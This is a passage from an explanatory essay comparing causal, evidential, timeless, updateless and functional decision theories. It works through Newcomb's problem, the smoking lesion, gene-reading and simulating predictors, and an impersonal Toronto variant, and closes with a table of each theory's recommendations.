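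Oesterheld worried that timeless decision theory would become EDT if it counted rough simulations. The commenter he was talking to agreed that the two would be very similar whenever the evidence concerned the unknown output of your own decision. The commenter said that under both theories you try to "join the winning team", but under timeless decision theory you do so only when the team you are on is identical to the action you take.

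A better way to distinguish a study from a simulation is by whether the reasoning in it determines the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the simulation reasons as you do and determines what is in the box. In a medical study, the subjects may reason as you do, but their choices don't make you ill. A gene does, and nobody's reasoning determines who carries it. Suppose that every subject in Fred's study reasoned exactly as he does. If his reasoning had led to a different choice, theirs would have too, but the same people would have carried the gene. So a follower of timeless decision theory can accept that the subjects of the older studies were simulations to some degree and still conclude that Fred may smoke.

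This defence fails if somebody uses the subjects' choices to decide what happens to you.

### Why is Omega reading that gene?

Wei Dai pointed out that Omega might do this. His online post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the starting point for updateless decision theory, asks readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI that has to choose an output. If you think of yourself as an algorithm, your choice is also the choice of everyone else who runs it. Wei Dai argued that what these people should do in Oesterheld's problem depends on how Omega came to look at the two-boxing gene.

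For example, in an invented population of 1,000 people, 400 have a gene that makes them reason in the updateless way, 300 have a gene that compels them to take both boxes, and 300 have a gene that compels them to take only one.

First suppose that Omega searches for the most common gene that is correlated with taking both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty for everyone who has it. If the updateless people take both boxes, Omega will find their gene, and they will get $1,000 each. If they take one box, Omega will find the 300 people's two-boxing gene instead, and the updateless people will get $1 million each, so they should take one box.

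Now suppose Omega picks a gene at random from all human genes and happens to pick one that is correlated with taking both boxes. The same people have this gene whatever the updateless people decide, so the same boxes contain the million. Taking both boxes gets the updateless people an extra $1,000 each and costs them nothing.

Wei Dai thought the random version was closer to the chewing-gum case, and that people feel drawn to taking one box because they imagine Omega searching. *Did EDT get it right all along?* also concludes that, if Omega searches, the genes of updateless agents indirectly serve as a simulation of their reasoning.

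Oesterheld wasn't convinced, and wondered whether the random version was like Newcomb's problem at all if Omega usually reads some unrelated gene. In his own story, Omega always reads the two-boxing gene, just as CGTA always causes abscesses. He also suggested that by refusing gum, you might change whether other updateless people chew it, and so whether they have CGTA.

His first point is reasonable, because anyone telling a story in which Omega always reads the two-boxing gene has to explain how Omega identified it. His second point isn't a reason to refuse the gum. If all the updateless people gave up gum, CGTA might no longer be correlated with chewing, but the people who carried it would still get abscesses, since no one in Yudkowsky's story picks out people who chew and gives them abscesses.

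### A simulation that changes no correlation

Treutlein used a second version of Coin Flip Creation to question whether a simulation should matter. Omega still tosses a coin and creates you as someone who will take one box or both, but it then simulates your choice and fills the opaque box according to the result. The coin, your choice and the money match exactly as before.

EDT recommends taking one box in both versions. Treutlein assumed for the sake of argument that updateless decision theory would recommend taking both boxes in the first version, and thought it would probably recommend taking one in the second. He found it confusing that the best choice could change when the correlations stayed the same.

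Followers of CDT accept that two cases with the same statistics can call for different choices. Two worlds could have identical figures for smoking and lung cancer, with cigarettes causing the disease in one and a gene causing it in the other. CDT advises against smoking only in the first. Logical dependence is supposed to work in a similar way. Treutlein's pair of cases therefore shows that updateless decision theory uses more than correlations, which its followers already accept.

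But the second version may still bother them. The coin has already settled what the simulation will show, so Omega could skip the simulation and fill the same boxes. Treutlein can fairly ask why a step that never changes anybody's winnings should change the advice. A follower of FDT would answer that she is asking what would happen if her reasoning came out differently, and that in the second version the money would depend on her reasoning rather than on the coin. This will not persuade someone who rejects such questions on the grounds that the coin makes a different outcome impossible.

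### What if everyone gets the same prediction?

Neal thinks you should take both boxes if the prediction comes from statistics about other people. To persuade those who would smoke but take one box, he describes an "impersonal" Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor estimates how many people in a population would take one box, without examining anyone individually. If the majority would, it puts the million in everybody's opaque box. Otherwise it leaves them all empty.

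Suppose that the population is the adults of Toronto, and you know that the share who take one box is either 80 percent or 20 percent. You think these equally likely, and you consider yourself a typical Torontonian. If you take one box, the probability that the majority does is:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if you take both boxes, the probability that the majority takes one box falls to 0.2. Taking one box is therefore worth $800,000 under EDT, and taking both is worth $201,000. Under CDT, taking both is better by $1,000.

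The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for taking one box fails here, because either everyone finds the million or no one does. People who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than their neighbours who take one. Yet before they open the boxes, those who take one expect to be rich and those who take both expect to be poor, because each person treats her own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

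Neal moves from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem in stages. He begins with a lesion that affects desire, then considers one that affects the decision rule, then the impersonal problem, and finally a predictor that sorts people into categories. In all of them, the choice and the bad outcome share causes that the person is unsure about. In Toronto, these might include the climate, shared genes or a book from a local shop. Taking both boxes is better whatever the causes are, so Neal thinks it is also better when you don't know them. He suspects that people take one box because they can't picture so many possible causes and fall into quasi-magical thinking.

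The philosopher John Pollock argued similarly that if the predictor relied on a gene and you could pay $500 for a test for it, you should take both boxes whatever the result, so you should save the $500 and take both now. Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that choosing before the test is a different decision from choosing after it, because your choice is evidence about the box's contents only before the test.

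Neal finds EDT's treatment of such tests irrational. He thinks it would recommend that a smoker whose lesion affects her decision rule pay for a test and then smoke whatever the result. Whether EDT recommends this with Fred's figures depends on how sure he is of what he will do, assuming that asking for a test is no evidence about the gene. If his chance of having the gene is 6.5 percent, being tested and then smoking is worth −5.5, against −2 for refraining untested, so he should turn down even a free test. If he is almost certain that he will refrain, his chance of having the gene is about 2 percent. Being tested and then smoking is then worth −1, so he should pay for the test. Both recommendations look strange, though Ahmed's reply still applies.

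For a follower of FDT, the impersonal problem does less to connect Newcomb's problem with the medical ones. Unlike the subjects of a medical study, the Torontonians determine what is in your box. If enough of them reason exactly as you do, your reasoning may determine what the majority chooses. FDT could therefore recommend that you take one box in Toronto but that Fred smoke a cigarette.

### You may be the simulation

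Neal thinks a predictor could not be right, say, 99.99 percent of the time using statistics alone. Your choice might depend on whether an old memory comes back to you or your pencil breaks during a calculation, so the predictor would have to simulate your thoughts and surroundings in detail. Neal assumes such a simulation would be conscious and believe it was you. If so, you could not tell while deliberating whether you were the real person or the simulation.

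If you are the real person, leaving the $1,000 behind costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, your choice of one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real person's box. Neal assumes that you care about the real person either way, since she has your thoughts and you may well be her. If you think the two possibilities equally likely, the advantage of taking one box under CDT is:

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

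Under EDT, the advantage of taking one box is $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy. This is larger than under CDT because EDT also counts your choice as evidence of what the other version of you does. Both theories recommend taking one box, so Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer whichever way the predictor works. He also argues that a near-perfect predictor can't support EDT against CDT, since the two theories agree about that case.

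FDT reaches the same choice for a different reason. It requires the predictor to run your decision procedure, but the simulation need not be conscious. Neal's argument depends on consciousness, because you would know that you weren't the simulation if it had none. He thinks you should then treat the prediction like any other statistical prediction and take both boxes. A simulation that didn't care what happened to the real person would also undermine his argument, though he doubts that such indifference is coherent.

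Neal allows that you and your simulations may act differently. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and all four versions of you choose at random with the same probabilities. The best policy is to take one box about 99.98 percent of the time. The average winnings are then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if all four always took one box. This tiny gain exists only because different versions of you can make different choices.

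Oesterheld's repaired study creates a similar uncertainty. Its subjects also read about a study, so you can't be sure that you aren't one of them. But this gives a follower of CDT little reason to take one box, because one subject's choice will rarely change the result of a large study, and any benefit would go to strangers.

### Does your decision theory affect the prediction?

Sjölander attributes the difference to a single arrow in his structural models. In his model of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision theory a person follows to the prediction. His model of the smoking lesion has no arrow from the theory to the lesion, and the theory can affect cancer only through the act.

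He again takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who can make everyone follow one theory. The average winnings are:

$1,000 × (share who take both boxes) + $1,000,000 × (share whom the predictor expects to take one)

If everyone follows CDT, they all take both boxes. If everyone follows EDT and the predictor is accurate enough, they all take one. CDT produces higher average winnings if switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a "both boxes" prediction by less than $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 0.001.

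If the predictor reads only DNA and already knows which gene to look for, teaching people a different theory won't change what it finds, so Δ is zero and CDT does better. The same is true if it uses only age and sex. But a predictor might also observe things that a person's decision theory affects, and Sjölander suggests eye movements, body language and brain activity. If these made it even 0.2 percentage points more likely to predict that followers of CDT will take both boxes, EDT would do better. With a perfect simulation, Δ is 1.

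The condition doesn't depend on whether the simulation is conscious, and it doesn't separate simulations from statistics the way Neal does. A purely statistical predictor could pass the 0.001 mark by watching people's eyes. Wei Dai's searching Omega could pass it too, because changing everyone's decision theory might change which gene goes with taking both boxes.

However, Sjölander's result is advice for a policy-maker who acts before the predictor does. A follower of CDT could agree that everyone should learn EDT in childhood and still take both boxes once the predictor had left.

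### From a gene to an exact copy

The theories are easier to compare if the boxes stay the same and only the source of Omega's information changes. In the first row of the table, Omega reads a gene it picked at random. In the next three rows, it fills your opaque box if most members of a group took one box. In the last row, it fills the box only if an exact copy of you takes one box.

| What Omega goes by | CDT | EDT | FDT |
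|---|---|---|---|
| A gene that happens to go with taking both boxes | Both | One, if your choice is still evidence about the gene | Both |
| People who knew nothing about the study | Both | One, if you think you are even slightly like them | Both |
| People who had read the same study as you | Both | One | One, if enough of them may reason as you do |
| People with your information and decision rule | Both | One | One |
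| An exact copy of you | Both, or one if you might be the copy | One | One |

CDT changes its advice only in the last row, because if you might be the copy, your own act might cause Omega to fill the box. That reason is principled, but it depends on whether a copy or simulation would be conscious, and most people wouldn't expect a decision theory to depend on that. If you know that you are the original, CDT recommends taking both boxes, however exact the copy is.

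EDT does not treat simulations as a special case. A copy of you normally gives you much stronger evidence than a crowd of strangers does, but evidence from strangers can still exceed EDT's threshold of a tenth of a percentage point. That threshold is exact, and it depends on the sums of money, not on how Omega makes its prediction.

FDT changes its advice somewhere between the second row and the fourth. A commenter on *Did EDT get it right all along?* helps to explain why with an example. Suppose Omega examined you ten years ago and worked out what you would do in the traditional Newcomb's problem. If you now face a different version, your present reasoning is about a different question, so the logical dependence is "shattered" and you should take both boxes. If Omega instead worked out what you would do in the version you now face, the dependence remains and you should take one. Subjects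 who had never heard of the study were also answering a different question from yours, so the choices of even those who reasoned as you do are little evidence of where your present reasoning will lead.

The third row is harder. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 informed subjects reason exactly as you do, and Omega fills the box if more than 500 subjects took one box. Your reasoning settles what those 50 people did, but it affects your box only if between 451 and 500 of the other 950 took one box. Whatever the 50 did, the box would be empty if fewer than 451 of the others took one box and full if more than 500 did. If you think there is more than a 0.1 percent chance that the number was between 451 and 500, FDT recommends taking one box.

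So FDT can be almost as sensitive to weak evidence as EDT is, although it counts only the subjects whose reasoning matches yours. There is a principled point at which FDT's advice changes, but its followers may be unable to find that point. Researchers can discover causes through observation and experiment, but they have no comparable method for discovering which things depend logically on a person's reasoning. *Functional Decision Theory* calls this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Without such a method, a follower of FDT who reads about a thousand informed strangers has to guess whether 50, five or none of them reason as she does.
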